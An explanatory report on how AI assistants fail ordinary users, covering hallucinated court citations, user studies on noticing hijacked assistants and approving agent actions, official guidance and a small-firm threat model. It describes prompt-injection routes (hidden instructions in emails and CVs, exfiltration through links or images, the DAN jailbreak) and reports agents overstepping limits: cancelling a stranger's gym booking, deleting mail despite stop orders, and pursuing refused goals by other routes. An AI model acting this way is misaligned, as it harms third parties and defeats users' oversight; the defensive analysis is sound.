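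LawDistrict examined 3,609 errors. In 53% the cited case did not exist, in 26% the case was real but did not support the filing's description of it, and in 20% the filing attributed words to a judge that do not appear in the ruling. These shares probably understate the second and third problems, because a clerk can discover in a minute that a case is missing from a legal database but has to read a real ruling to see that a lawyer has misdescribed it.

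Penalties for similar conduct vary widely. A Louisiana judge fined a lawyer $1,000 in May 2026 and ordered him to take a three-hour course. The next month, a Mississippi judge fined four lawyers from both sides of one case a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from her court for two years. As of March, the heaviest penalty in the database came from an Oregon dispute over a family winery, in which the plaintiff's lawyers had filed 15 invented citations and eight false quotations. The judge permanently dismissed the plaintiff's $29 million claim and ordered the lawyers to pay more than $90,000 in legal fees, on top of an earlier $15,500 penalty for one of them.

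Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who make such errors still win because they were right on the law, and the Louisiana judge granted part of the motion that contained the false quotations. Even so, the other side has to spend time and money looking for rulings that don't exist.

### Whether the cases have levelled off

Legal Reader's figures from Charlotin's database show 526 US cases in the whole of 2025 and 574 in the first half of 2026. On those figures, the monthly rate more than doubled, which seems to contradict Charlotin's statement that cases have levelled off.

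New entries rose from about three a day in the second half of 2025 to about five a day early in 2026 and have stayed near five since, so a comparison with the whole of 2025 doesn't show when the increase took place. The US figures follow the same pattern. The 574 cases come to about three a day, as does the rise from 1,116 in June to 1,492 on 10 October. The eightfold annual increase that AFP reported in June also mainly reflects the earlier growth. The evidence supports Charlotin if "levelled off" means that the number of new cases per month has stopped growing. That number has settled at its highest level so far, adding about 150 cases a month to the total.

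The number of errors can change even when the number of database entries stays steady. Judges' decisions take time to reach the database, so the most recent figures may rise, and the people who submit and check entries can handle only a limited number. However, if more people now use AI to write legal documents, a constant number of cases could mean that each document is less likely to contain fabricated material. Nobody has counted the court filings written with AI, so that rate can't be calculated.

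eDiscovery Today considered whether the growth in 2025 might reflect better detection, and objected that searchers would then have turned up many more old cases from 2023 and 2024. The objection has some force against the idea that people merely became better at finding rulings. It is weaker against the idea that judges and lawyers became more alert. A false citation that nobody noticed in 2023 produced no ruling about AI, so there is nothing for a later searcher to find.

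### From Mata to Flycatcher

The first case to become widely known was Mata v. Avianca, in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata was suing the airline over a knee injury from a serving cart. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for precedents, and the brief cited several rulings that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers could not find them and told the court. When the judge asked for copies, Mata's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had made up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the answer was yes.

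The judge fined the two lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000, and separately dismissed Mata's claim because he had filed it too late. Willison hoped the worldwide newspaper coverage would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, but later called that hope naive.

In June 2025, the defendant's lawyer in Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, a trademark case in the same federal court, filed a brief that cited 60 cases. The court found that 14 of them did not exist. When asked to explain himself, the lawyer filed a response that contained another false citation. He then submitted a further brief with yet another while the judge was still considering what to do.

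According to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), the lawyer testified that he had looked for cases on the internet and then put his brief through three rounds of AI review. He never checked the citations himself. The Louisiana lawyer also relied on AI instead of looking up the sources. After a law clerk found invented quotations in his first draft, he asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it.

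In February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment, which means that the defendant lost without a trial. It was enough that the lawyer knew his method was very likely to produce false cases and used it anyway; the court did not need to find that he knew the cases were false. In October she also ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the lawyer who had uncovered the citations. The default judgment was a greater loss for the client, who had not written any of the briefs.

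### A false citation in a signed order

In both New York cases, somebody caught the error before the court relied on it. Nobody did in a California dispute between former partners, Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz, over a Labrador retriever named Kyra. Munoz had refused to let Torres Campos visit the dog, and her lawyer cited two rulings in support. One did not exist, and the other was a real case, cited with the wrong year, that had nothing to do with pets.

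Torres Campos's lawyer did not notice that the two citations were false. He repeated them in his reply and in the draft order he prepared for the judge after his client lost. The judge signed the order, which made the false precedents part of an official decision. They were discovered only when Torres Campos appealed. Munoz's lawyer then insisted that the missing case was real and added three more false references to it.

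It is unclear whether AI invented the first citation, although the Los Angeles Times describes the incident as an example of AI hallucination. The citation came from a Reddit article by a blogger who wrote about pet custody. A friend sent the article to Munoz, who gave it to her lawyer, and neither checked it. The lawyer conceded only that the false citations "may have" come from AI tools. Nobody established where the blogger had found the cited case.

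The appeal court fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000 but let the decision in her client's favour stand, partly because the other side had not checked the citations either. The route from Reddit to a signed order matters to users wherever the claim came from, because each person along it had some reason to think that someone else had verified the claim, and each new document made it look better established.

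### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Few comparable cases from ordinary office work have become public. In the best-known case, the Australian arm of the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report in 2025 for the country's employment department on a computer system that penalizes jobseekers. The contract was worth about A$440,000. After the department published the report, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

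In October, Deloitte supplied a corrected version disclosing that the team had used an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The firm did not publicly blame the model for the errors. The department said the report's main findings and recommendations still stood. If so, the invented references did limited damage to the advice, but readers of the original version could not have known that.

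Rudge found the errors because he knew the field well enough to doubt a book that the report attributed to a fellow academic. If the department had kept the report internal, he would never have seen it.

### Why courts catch what workplaces miss

Legal citations are easy to check against public records, and opposing lawyers have a reason to check them, because exposing a false one helps their side. Judge Failla's fee award adds a financial motive. The sanctioned lawyer had argued that tracing his citations was unnecessary, and Failla replied that courts depend on lawyers to report each other's errors. A judge's ruling on a false citation is usually public, so Charlotin can add it to his list.

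Most work lacks these conditions. If an assistant tells the purchasing manager that a supplier "rarely delivers late", no public register will show that the claim is false, and no opponent is paid to check it. A colleague who does find the error will probably just correct it. Likewise, in the Louisiana case, nobody outside the lawyer's office would have heard about the invented quotations if he had checked his brief properly after the clerk's warning.

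The number of cases on record is therefore the product of three things:

recorded cases = errors × share that somebody notices × share of those that become public

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 court filings contain AI errors, and that somebody notices a fifth of them, all of which lead to a public ruling. Suppose a million business documents also contain AI errors, and that colleagues notice 5% of them, of which one in 10,000 becomes public. The public record would then contain 2,000 cases from courts and five from businesses, a ratio of 400 to 1, even though 100 times as many business documents as court filings contained errors.

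The same distortion affects any comparison of hallucination with attacks. The records contain more than 2,000 court cases involving hallucination and only a handful of incidents involving manipulated input, but researchers staged and then announced most of the recorded attacks. Their number therefore depends on how many researchers are looking and which products they choose. A criminal who planted a false memory would have no reason to disclose it, and the MemGhost tests suggest that many victims would not notice. Poisoned training data gives an ordinary user even less to report.

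Ranking the threats by money instead gives the opposite order. Recorded monetary sanctions for AI errors in US courts had passed $1.15 million by mid-2026, according to LawDistrict, while the Binance thieves took more than 5,000 times as much in one operation. But the theft figure includes steps that needed no AI, and the sanctions figure leaves out lost lawsuits and the time opponents spent searching for cases that did not exist.

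## Whether users notice, and what they hand over

Court records list only the errors that somebody caught. To judge how many go unnoticed, researchers have tested whether people can tell a wrong answer from a right one, whether they notice that an assistant is working for someone else, and what they let an agent do when it asks for permission.

### Judging an answer by how it reads

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 American adults to read 40 AI answers each to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimate the chance that each answer was correct, without looking anything up. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

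The researchers measured how well participants told correct answers from wrong ones by pairing one of each and counting how often a participant had given the correct answer the higher estimate. Guessing would score 50%. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored 75% to 78%. The probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

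A second experiment varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when they saw only the answer and a statement such as "I am sure", which is not a reliable difference.

Expressions of doubt worked better. Participants trusted an answer less when it began with "I am not sure", and they judged answers more accurately when this wording matched the model's internal probability. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if someone has no better source. Across these tests, participants were right 33% of the time when they overruled the model, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

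In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues tested expressions of doubt on 404 people, using medical questions and a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants were less likely to agree with it and more likely to answer correctly, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

The models in both studies are old. Steyvers and colleagues also chose questions of varied difficulty, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, far fewer than a current assistant would on everyday questions. The finding about length is more likely to still hold, because it concerns readers rather than models.

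### What people say about their own checking

People who use AI at work may not check its answers, even when they can. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) reports a survey of 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 tasks they had done with AI. Workers who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those who were more confident in their own skills reported more. The survey relied on workers' memories of their own effort, and it cannot show that confidence in the AI caused them to think less critically.

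Consumers say they are fairly careful when they use AI for financial decisions. *AI Consumer Research*, a survey of 5,026 UK adults commissioned in April 2026 by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, included 630 who had used AI when choosing a financial product. Depending on the product, 62% to 80% said they had compared the AI's advice with other information. However, people have an obvious reason to compare credit cards or insurance policies, and they may be less inclined to check a routine summary at work.

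YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, found that 14% of those who write with AI had used it to write whole documents or messages that they sent unedited. Some of them may have read the text and found nothing to change.

Such survey answers are weak evidence of what people do. The lawyers who filed invented cases had a professional duty to check them, and would probably have said in a survey that they took that duty seriously. In an experiment with hijacked assistants, about three-quarters of the participants said beforehand that they often checked AI output. They noticed attacks 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the other participants.

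### Spotting a hijacked assistant

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiment. The researchers recruited 303 people online, and each did three of nine realistic tasks with an assistant that the researchers had hijacked. In one task the participant chose among job applicants, and a hidden instruction in a CV changed the ranking. In another the participant booked a trip, and the assistant's price tool inflated a competitor's fare to favour one company. The researchers then asked neutrally whether anything had seemed unusual.

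| Warning that participants saw | Answered "yes" or "unsure" |
|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% |
| A small reminder beside every reply | 20.0% |
| An alert that interrupted the task when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7% could also describe the attack correctly when they had seen just the disclaimer.

The paper's figures are not fully consistent. It gives the sizes of the three groups as 101, 103 and 99 in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. It also reports that 85 participants, or 28%, noticed an attack, so the percentages in the table may be shares of tasks rather than of people. Because every task included an attack, the study doesn't show how many people would have answered "unsure" about an assistant that hadn't been hijacked. Even by the highest count of people who noticed, more than seven in ten participants finished three tasks with a hijacked assistant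 and reported nothing odd.

The alerts helped most where checking was easy. When planted instructions spoiled a cover letter, the share of users who noticed rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. For the rigged travel prices, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%. Users can spot a bad letter by reading it, but they have to look up a fare to find out that it is inflated. The purchasing manager's comparison of bids is more like the fares.

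An alert in a real product would also be less reliable. The researchers had planted the attacks, so their software could interrupt at the right moment. A product would have to detect the attack first, and frequent false alarms would teach users to dismiss the alerts. Even in the experiment, participants who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack often said they trusted the assistant more. Some took the warnings as a sign that the system was well protected.

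Technical expertise did not help people notice attacks. Among participants who saw only the disclaimer, IT specialists noticed 6.8% of attacks and others noticed 9.6%. Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox", but the gap is small enough to be due to chance. They also recommend scepticism, because participants who had little trust in the assistant's work during a task noticed 23% of attacks, compared with 7% for the others. But it could equally be that people lose trust after they spot something odd.

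### Approving what an agent asks to do

With a permission prompt, users decide whether to allow a specific action just before the agent takes it. This should be easier than finding a flaw in a finished answer. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had set. The other seven, such as reading private messages or announcing publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks.

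One group decided whether to allow each action. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to them, including all seven that went too far. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

| Who decided | Excessive actions approved when the agent asked | Excessive actions blocked overall |
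|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 40% | 60% |
| An AI reviewer, then the user | 46% | 54% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 67% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules had the least protection, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. The 16 "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions that they covered. Participants in all three groups felt very much in control.

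Users who decided on every action took about eight seconds per decision. The prompts described in plain words what the agent would do, including the amount, recipient or data involved, so unclear language does not explain the approvals.

Yan's percentages do not measure how often people approve without reading, because the study did not track reading, and a participant who hadn't asked for $12 of travel insurance may still have thought it was a good idea. Nothing real was at stake, and the agent overstepped by itself rather than on an attacker's orders. Assignment was not fully random, because all the late recruits went into the group with rules.

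Real approval prompts are often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of those 105, the user had switched on automatic approval, known as "YOLO mode", often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt had displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. Approving a setup script, for instance, looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they do not show how many users approve everything.

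*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval of an agent's requests may come from habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Refusing a request stops one action, but the agent may keep pursuing the same goal. One interviewee refused several requests, and the agent carried on by another approach. The interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the boundary.

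A confirmation prompt protects the user only if the software enforces it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting emails from her inbox anyway and ignored her order to stop. An attacker can also try to keep the agent from asking. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes a malicious email add-on that instructed agents to copy every message to the attacker without asking permission or mentioning it.

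Software that enforces a user's rules must also recognise which actions those rules cover. Yan's prototype, which sorted an agent's tools by their likely consequences, let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents and found sizeable gaps in usability, transparency and user control.

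### How much access people give

Ordinary users began letting agents work with their files, calendars and browsers in early 2026, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Surveys since then suggest that a minority of users do this, and that fewer give agents access to their money than to their email.

The consultancy EY surveyed more than 18,000 adults in 23 markets (*AI could increasingly take over decision‑making from humans*, 2026). In the previous six months, 84% had used AI and 16% had used a system that acted without human intervention. About one in ten users let AI handle purchases, fill shopping carts or carry out routine banking. EY sells advice on adopting AI, and respondents may differ over what counts as acting without human intervention.

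In the FCA's survey, 24% of the 769 people who used AI for personal finance tasks had uploaded documents such as bank statements, and 14% had given an AI tool ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. The latter group was about 2% of everyone surveyed. Of all respondents, 13% said they would let an AI see their banking data in real time in the future, and 70% said they would not.

Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, reports much higher figures. According to TechRadar, the firm's 2026 report found that consumers had given agents access to email (36%), web browsers (33%), messaging apps (31%), cloud storage (29%), calendars (27%), health apps (23%) and financial accounts (20%). The article does not specify which group these percentages describe. If they cover only people who use agents, and if those are 16% of adults, as in EY's survey, then about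 6% of adults have connected their email and 3% their financial accounts. The 3% would be close to the FCA's 2%, although the surveys covered different countries and used different questions.

Email access matters more than its ranking suggests, because permission to read and send mail alone gives an AI system the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out.

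A widespread belief that AI is safe does not explain why people hand over this access. In *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026), the Pew Research Center reports a February survey in which 71% of US adults expected their own data to become less safe as AI spreads. However, the people who worry may be partly different from those who connect their accounts.

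Frequent users also seem to overrate their knowledge. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 US adults in summer 2026, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but they averaged 49% when judging whether 12 statements about it were accurate, roughly what they would score by guessing between two options. Similarly, the FCA found that 41% of people who used AI for their finances wrongly believed they would have a formal route to complain if investment advice from a general chatbot went wrong.

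### What phishing training suggests

Employers may hope to close these gaps by training their staff. The most closely related large tests of staff training concern phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to get the recipient to click a link or reveal a password.

The largest recent trial of phishing training took place at UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports on ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months with about 19,500 employees. Those who received training after falling for a message had a failure rate only 1.7% lower on average than those who received none. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than others. Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, so the trial shows more about training as employers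 usually deliver it than about what attentive staff could learn.

An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), found that training may even backfire. Over 15 months, more than 14,000 employees at one company received simulated phishing emails, and some of those who clicked were sent to an optional training page. In the group with training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the group without it. The experiment did not test compulsory training.

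Training people to spot a hijacked assistant may help even less than training them to spot phishing. Li and colleagues point out that people can be suspicious of an unexpected email, whereas users chose the assistant and gave it the task themselves. A phishing email also contains clues, such as an odd sender address or a link to the wrong site, while a manipulated summary may contain none.

Practice with simulated attacks might work better than a course. More than 90% of participants who noticed an attack after seeing Li's reminders or alerts said they would be more cautious in future. But that group was small, and they reported only an intention. People often give sensible answers when a question draws their attention to a risk. When the UK communications regulator Ofcom showed online adults a scam email, 82% indicated that they would respond safely, but a real scam email arrives without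 a question to alert them.

Training could also teach staff habits that don't depend on noticing anything wrong, such as looking up every supplier's price before signing or not connecting the company's bank account to the assistant. The phishing trials mostly measured whether people recognised a deceptive message, so their poor results are weak evidence about these habits.

### What careful checking can reveal

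A user who reads closely can catch output that is visibly defective or contradicts something they already know, such as gibberish, a total that does not add up, a spoiled letter, or an invented detail about their own firm. Li's results suggest that many people miss even these errors when they are concentrating on a task. Users can catch more by opening the document that the assistant summarised. The purchasing manager would find the cancellation fee on the supplier's page and see that the page mentions no safety certificate.

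The manager cannot tell from the supplier's page whether the supplier is reliable or the price is fair. To check, the manager needs an independent source, such as a rival's quotation or a previous customer, just as a lawyer needs the court's records to expose a false precedent.

Other failures, such as a slight bias towards one brand or a false note saved in the assistant's memory, may leave nothing in the answer for the user to check. An assistant that has forwarded a contract to an outsider can still give an accurate summary of it. The manager might find the message in the sent folder, but in one of Li's scenarios the hijacked assistant also deleted the sent message.

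## What official advice tells users to do, and how well the evidence supports it

A user who checks every answer can still miss an email that the assistant sent without mentioning it. Official advice was slow to cover this risk. In 2023 it dealt mainly with what people type into an AI system and whether to believe the output, while much of the advice from 2026 deals with how much to let the system do.

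### The Australian-led guides

In November 2023 the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advised individuals to treat AI like any other online service and ask four questions. Does the system have a good reputation? Do I need to share this information with it? How will it use my information? What can I do to make sure the output is accurate and suitable? The agency listed data poisoning and adversarial inputs among the risks, but only the question about reputation helps much with either. It did not list hallucination, although the question about accuracy covers it.

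*Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a joint guide led by the Australian Signals Directorate in January 2024, added hallucination to the threats covered. It lists twelve questions for organisations, on subjects from multi-factor authentication to what they will do if something goes wrong. The directorate's announcement, *New guidance for engaging with artificial intelligence* (2024), condensed the advice into five steps. One is to have suitably qualified staff set up and maintain the system, which a firm without IT staff cannot do.

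Several of the twelve questions assume that the organisation runs or trains its own model. For example, the guide recommends backing up the model and its training data so that the organisation can retrain after a poisoning attack, but a firm that subscribes to a chatbot has neither the model nor the data. The current web version opens with four actions that suit such a firm better: enter sensitive information only with approval, check results before using them, learn how the tool stores data, and follow workplace policy.

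New Zealand's cyber security centre released a guide for small businesses in January 2026, written with the Australian Signals Directorate and an Australian small-business council (NCSC-NZ, 2026). Four points on its nine-point checklist concern the firm's data, such as who owns it and whether the vendor will train models on it, and one concerns how to fact-check the output. None of the nine points covers whether the AI tool can send, delete or buy anything. The guide covers data poisoning only indirectly, by warning that weaknesses in a supplier's data or models can affect the business.

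In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide written with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

One of its examples could be about the purchasing manager. An organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. It gives the agent access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at the start. An attacker breaks into one of the agent's minor tools, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

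The guide is for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and some of its measures, such as a cryptographic identity for every agent, require specialists. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) applied the guide's main points to individuals in a short notice about an agent that had altered a gym booking.

### From DAN to hostile emails

The 2024 guide illustrates prompt injection with "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a jailbreak that OpenAI tried to block and users repeatedly revived with new versions. An earlier post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) likewise defined prompt injection as something a user does to a model. In January 2026, the small-business guide's glossary still placed the malicious instructions in "user inputs".

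The Australian Signals Directorate's 2024 guide recommends that organisations watch for rapid, repetitive prompts as a sign of automated prompt injection. This could reveal someone flooding a company's public chatbot with prompts, but a single email containing a hidden instruction would not produce that pattern, so a firm that looks only for repetitive prompts may miss it.

The agent guide describes the danger to users more accurately. In one example, an attacker puts instructions in a phishing email so that an agent monitoring the inbox will download malware. The guide also warns that web searches can bring planted instructions into an agent's context. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the BSI, describes similar attacks through websites, emails and code files. The BSI warns that even top AI providers struggle to defend against them, according to The Decoder's *Germany's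 cybersecurity agency issues new guidelines to protect LLMs from persistent threats*.

The meaning of "least privilege" also changed, from mainly limiting which employees could reach the model and its training data in the 2024 guide to mainly limiting what the agent itself can reach in the agent guide. Only the newer meaning matters to most users, who never handle training data but do decide whether an assistant can open their mail.

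### The gym booking

Android Authority reports that Andrew, an employee of an Australian AI company, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to book him into a gym class. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 according to Willison (2026), found a flaw that let it reserve classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked about moving up. The agent tested whether it could cancel the first person's reservation, and the cancellation went through. It then told Andrew that he had moved from fourth to third.

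The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* explains that the gym's software checked permissions when someone made a booking or joined a queue, but not when someone removed another customer. The agent could not restore the stranger's place, so the stranger would have had to rejoin at the back, and nobody appears to have told them.

The case falls outside the three threats because it involved no attacker, no poisoned data and no false statement. The Australian Signals Directorate links it to specification gaming, in which an agent reaches its stated goal by a shortcut that conflicts with what the user meant. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Andrew asked the agent to move him up. Schneier's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) says Andrew only asked whether that was possible. If that account is right, the agent treated a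 question as permission to experiment on a real person's booking.

The August notice advises individuals to give agents only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and approve their actions, particularly when other people or their services are involved. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* objects that booking things is the standard advertised use of an agent, and that nobody would think to add "without hacking anything" to such a request. The objection is fair to the advice about low-risk tasks, since booking a gym class sounds low-risk. It is weaker against the advice about approval, because Andrew could have refused if the software had made the agent ask before cancelling anything.

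### Advice from other countries and from developers

David C (2023) advised British organisations to be as careful with language models as with a product in beta testing, which they might not trust to carry out customers' transactions. By May 2026 the NCSC was recommending "tightly bounded pilots", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. In August, after several incidents, the NCSC published interim advice, and formal guidance is still to come. The interim advice recommends sandboxing, or running an agent in a closed-off environment. DIGIT also quotes a warning against relying on prompts alone to control an agent.

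The most practical consumer advice came from three Singapore agencies in November 2026, after Meta launched its personal agent Muse there. The Straits Times' *Singapore authorities urge strict limits on AI agent autonomy* reports that they advise people to start with read-only access and perhaps a secondary email account, to approve actions one at a time instead of choosing "always allow", and to set limits in the app's settings as well as in the chat. They also warn that an agent with access to an inbox may be able to read one-time passwords sent there. CNA's *Singapore authorities warn of privacy, security risks from personal AI agents* adds that users should keep agents away from banking, government and healthcare accounts, and that users may be liable for what an agent does.

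German advice is similar, but following some of it takes more effort. In BSI's *Agentic AI*, an episode of the agency's consumer podcast, the researcher Benjamin Bechtloff describes using a throwaway email address and phone number with his agent. He also bought a separate computer for it. Few people will do that, but a separate email account is free. He advises against giving agents access to payment methods and recommends that a person confirm any transaction.

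Developers also stress permissions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says the potential damage from an agent's failure grows directly with the trust and permissions that users give it. The rule is useful but leaves out weaknesses in other companies' systems. Andrew had not given his agent authority over other people's bookings, but a flaw in the gym's software let it remove a stranger.

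Some developers are also reducing the number of actions that users are asked to approve. Willison reports that Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default on several plans for Claude Code, its programming agent. This seems to go against the Singapore advice, but in the permission experiment users approved many excessive actions even when the agent asked every time.

### What each recommendation can do

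The table covers the main recommendations and the three threats. "Yes" in the last column means one person without IT staff can carry out a useful version of the recommendation.

| Recommendation | Poisoned data | Crafted inputs | Hallucination | Without IT staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the vendor carefully | The main defence for training data, but buyers cannot verify it | Large differences between models | Large differences between models | Partly |
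| Least privilege | Limits planted commands | Limits what a hijacked agent can do | Limits actions based on an error | Yes, in app settings |
| Human approval | May stop a planted command | May stop a visible action | May stop a mistaken action | Yes |
| Check outputs | Finds false claims, rarely a slant | Finds omissions if the user opens the source | The best defence | Yes |
| Logging | May record a planted command | May reveal hidden actions | Shows which sources the system used | Partly |
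| Trials | Unlikely to set off a backdoor | Find only crude weaknesses | Find frequent errors | Yes |
| Backups | Restore damaged files, not the model | Restore damaged files | Restore files changed by mistake | Yes, for the firm's own files |
| Incident plan | Limits further damage | Limits further damage | Helps to correct copies | Yes |

The advice to give an agent only the access it needs, known as least privilege, has the strongest support because it works even when the user notices nothing wrong. The "never" rules in the permission experiment are one example. The limit has to be in the software, as the Singapore agencies advise, because an agent may ignore an instruction typed in the chat. Software limits can have gaps too.

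Human approval is a weaker safeguard than the guides imply. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends it for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, and wants the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when it is required. Both points are sensible, but users in the experiment who received fewer requests did not refuse a larger share of the excessive ones. A useful request shows who will receive what and, unlike Manus's warning, comes before the action.

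Checking outputs is the right response to hallucination, provided the user checks them against something other than the AI's answer. The lawyers in the court cases failed to do this. The agent guide recommends confirming critical points against multiple sources, which need to be independent of one another.

Advice to look out for suspicious wording has much less support. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests that staff learn to recognise phrases such as "ignore instructions". But people would rarely see instructions planted in a web page, and the poor results of phishing training are another reason not to depend on staff noticing attacks. The centre's advice to have a person approve external emails, deletions and purchases is more useful, because it applies whether or not anyone suspects an attack.

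Gray Swan's tracker showed that the choice of vendor makes a large difference to input manipulation, but a vendor's general reputation is a poor guide to how well its model resists it. The small-business checklist suggests looking for a recognised security framework, and the guide's glossary mentions ISO 27001, a standard for how a company manages information security. Such certification is worth having, but it does not measure whether the company's model follows instructions hidden in an email. A buyer should also ask for recent injection tests of the whole product, run with the safeguards the buyer's firm will use.

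Users can do little about poisoned pretraining data except limit what the model is allowed to do and check important claims. Poisoned documents and memories are easier to deal with. A user can read an assistant's saved memories every few weeks and delete anything unfamiliar, and the Isle of Man centre recommends setting them to expire.

The other measures mostly help after something has gone wrong. For an ordinary user, logging means checking the agent's activity record and the sent-mail folder, which can show actions that don't appear in the chat window, but few people will read a long log every day. Trials mainly expose frequent hallucinations. Backups should cover the files that an agent can alter, since a small firm has no model to back up. An incident plan can be a single page that lists who disconnects the assistant, which passwords to change, and which customers or suppliers to warn.

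### A threat model for a five-person firm

Suppose the purchasing manager works for a five-person company that imports kitchen equipment and has no IT staff. The company's AI assistant reads the shared inbox, searches the web and sends email. The inbox contains contracts, customers' addresses and password-reset links for the company's other accounts.

These are the main things that can go wrong:

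| What could be harmed | By whom or what | Route | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, customer data and other accounts | A thief | An instruction hidden in an email makes the assistant forward messages | Restricting what the assistant can read or send |
| A purchasing decision | A supplier | A web page makes the assistant omit a fee or praise a brand | Reading the terms and asking a previous customer |
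| A payment | A fraudster | A false notice of new bank details appears in a summary as fact | Calling the supplier on a known number |
| A customer's order | The assistant itself | It invents a specification or answers the wrong customer | Checking the draft and the manufacturer's data sheet |
| Any of these | Whoever poisoned the model | A trigger, or a bias that is always present | Limited access and independent checks |

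Willison (2025) wrote *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* to help prevent thefts like the one in the first row. The firm's assistant fails his test because it has all three parts of the trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. In one of his examples, an attacker emails the assistant, asking it to forward password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. If this worked here, the thief could take over accounts that were never connected to the assistant.

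The firm cannot work out how likely this is from published attack rates. Suppose four thieves a year each send it one planted instruction, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, the rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, the firm has about a 0.8% chance of at least one theft that year. If each thief has prepared an attack that works half the time, the chance is 94%. The firm cannot know which figure is closer to the truth, but it can limit what a successful attack would achieve.

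Willison's advice to users who combine tools themselves is to avoid having all three parts together. Removing any one of them makes this kind of theft much harder, but the costs and remaining risks differ:

| Arrangement | Theft of private mail and files | Other harm that remains | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts present | Possible through a single email | Unauthorised messages, deleted mail, misleading summaries | Nothing |
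| No private data (a new email account and no company files) | Little to steal at first | Messages in the firm's name, misleading research | Help with existing mail and contracts |
| No untrusted content (only documents the firm wrote) | Unlikely unless an outside file gets in | Hallucinations, mistaken messages | Sorting mail and searching the web |
| No way out (the assistant reads mail and writes drafts only) | Blocked unless a person sends the data or clicks a planted link | Misleading summaries, false saved notes | Automatic replies and web searches |

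Each of these arrangements is easy to get wrong. The new account will hold private data once suppliers start sending quotations to it. A folder of "our own documents" may contain a supplier's PDF with hidden text. Even with email turned off, an assistant that can open web pages can send out stolen information by putting it in the address it requests. Willison notes that an assistant can also send information out by loading an image or giving the user a link to click.

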